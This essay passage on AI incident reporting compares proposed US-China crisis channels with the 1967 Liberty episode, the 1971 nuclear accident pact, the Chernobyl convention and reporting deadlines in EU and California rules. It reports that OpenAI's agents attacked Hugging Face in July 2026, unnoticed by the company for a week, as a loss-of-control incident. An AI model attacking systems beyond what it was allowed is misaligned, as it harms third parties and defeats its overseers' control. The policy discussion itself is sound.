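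In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American spy ship. President Johnson sent planes to help and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were in the air. If one country's AI broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government might use the new channel in the same way, to explain that the break-in was an accident.

But Johnson knew what his planes were doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and according to the company's own incident report, it realised only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Had the target been Chinese, for a week Trump could not have told Xi who was behind the attack, and he might have wrongly denied that Americans were involved.

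China has also left crisis calls from the United States unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Soviet leaders had just been through the Cuban missile crisis when they set up their hotline with Washington, and they wanted it to work. Chinese officials, however, have sometimes seemed to think such channels let Americans take risks near China safely, so they may see more value in refusing to answer.

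Two later agreements went further than the hotline. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross a border. The Soviet Union had kept quiet about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Both agreements define what a government must report, whereas the United States and China have not published a definition of an AI incident.

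A duty to tell a foreign government quickly would depend on companies telling their own government first. The European code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California usually allows fifteen days, but only 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Its law counts loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified.
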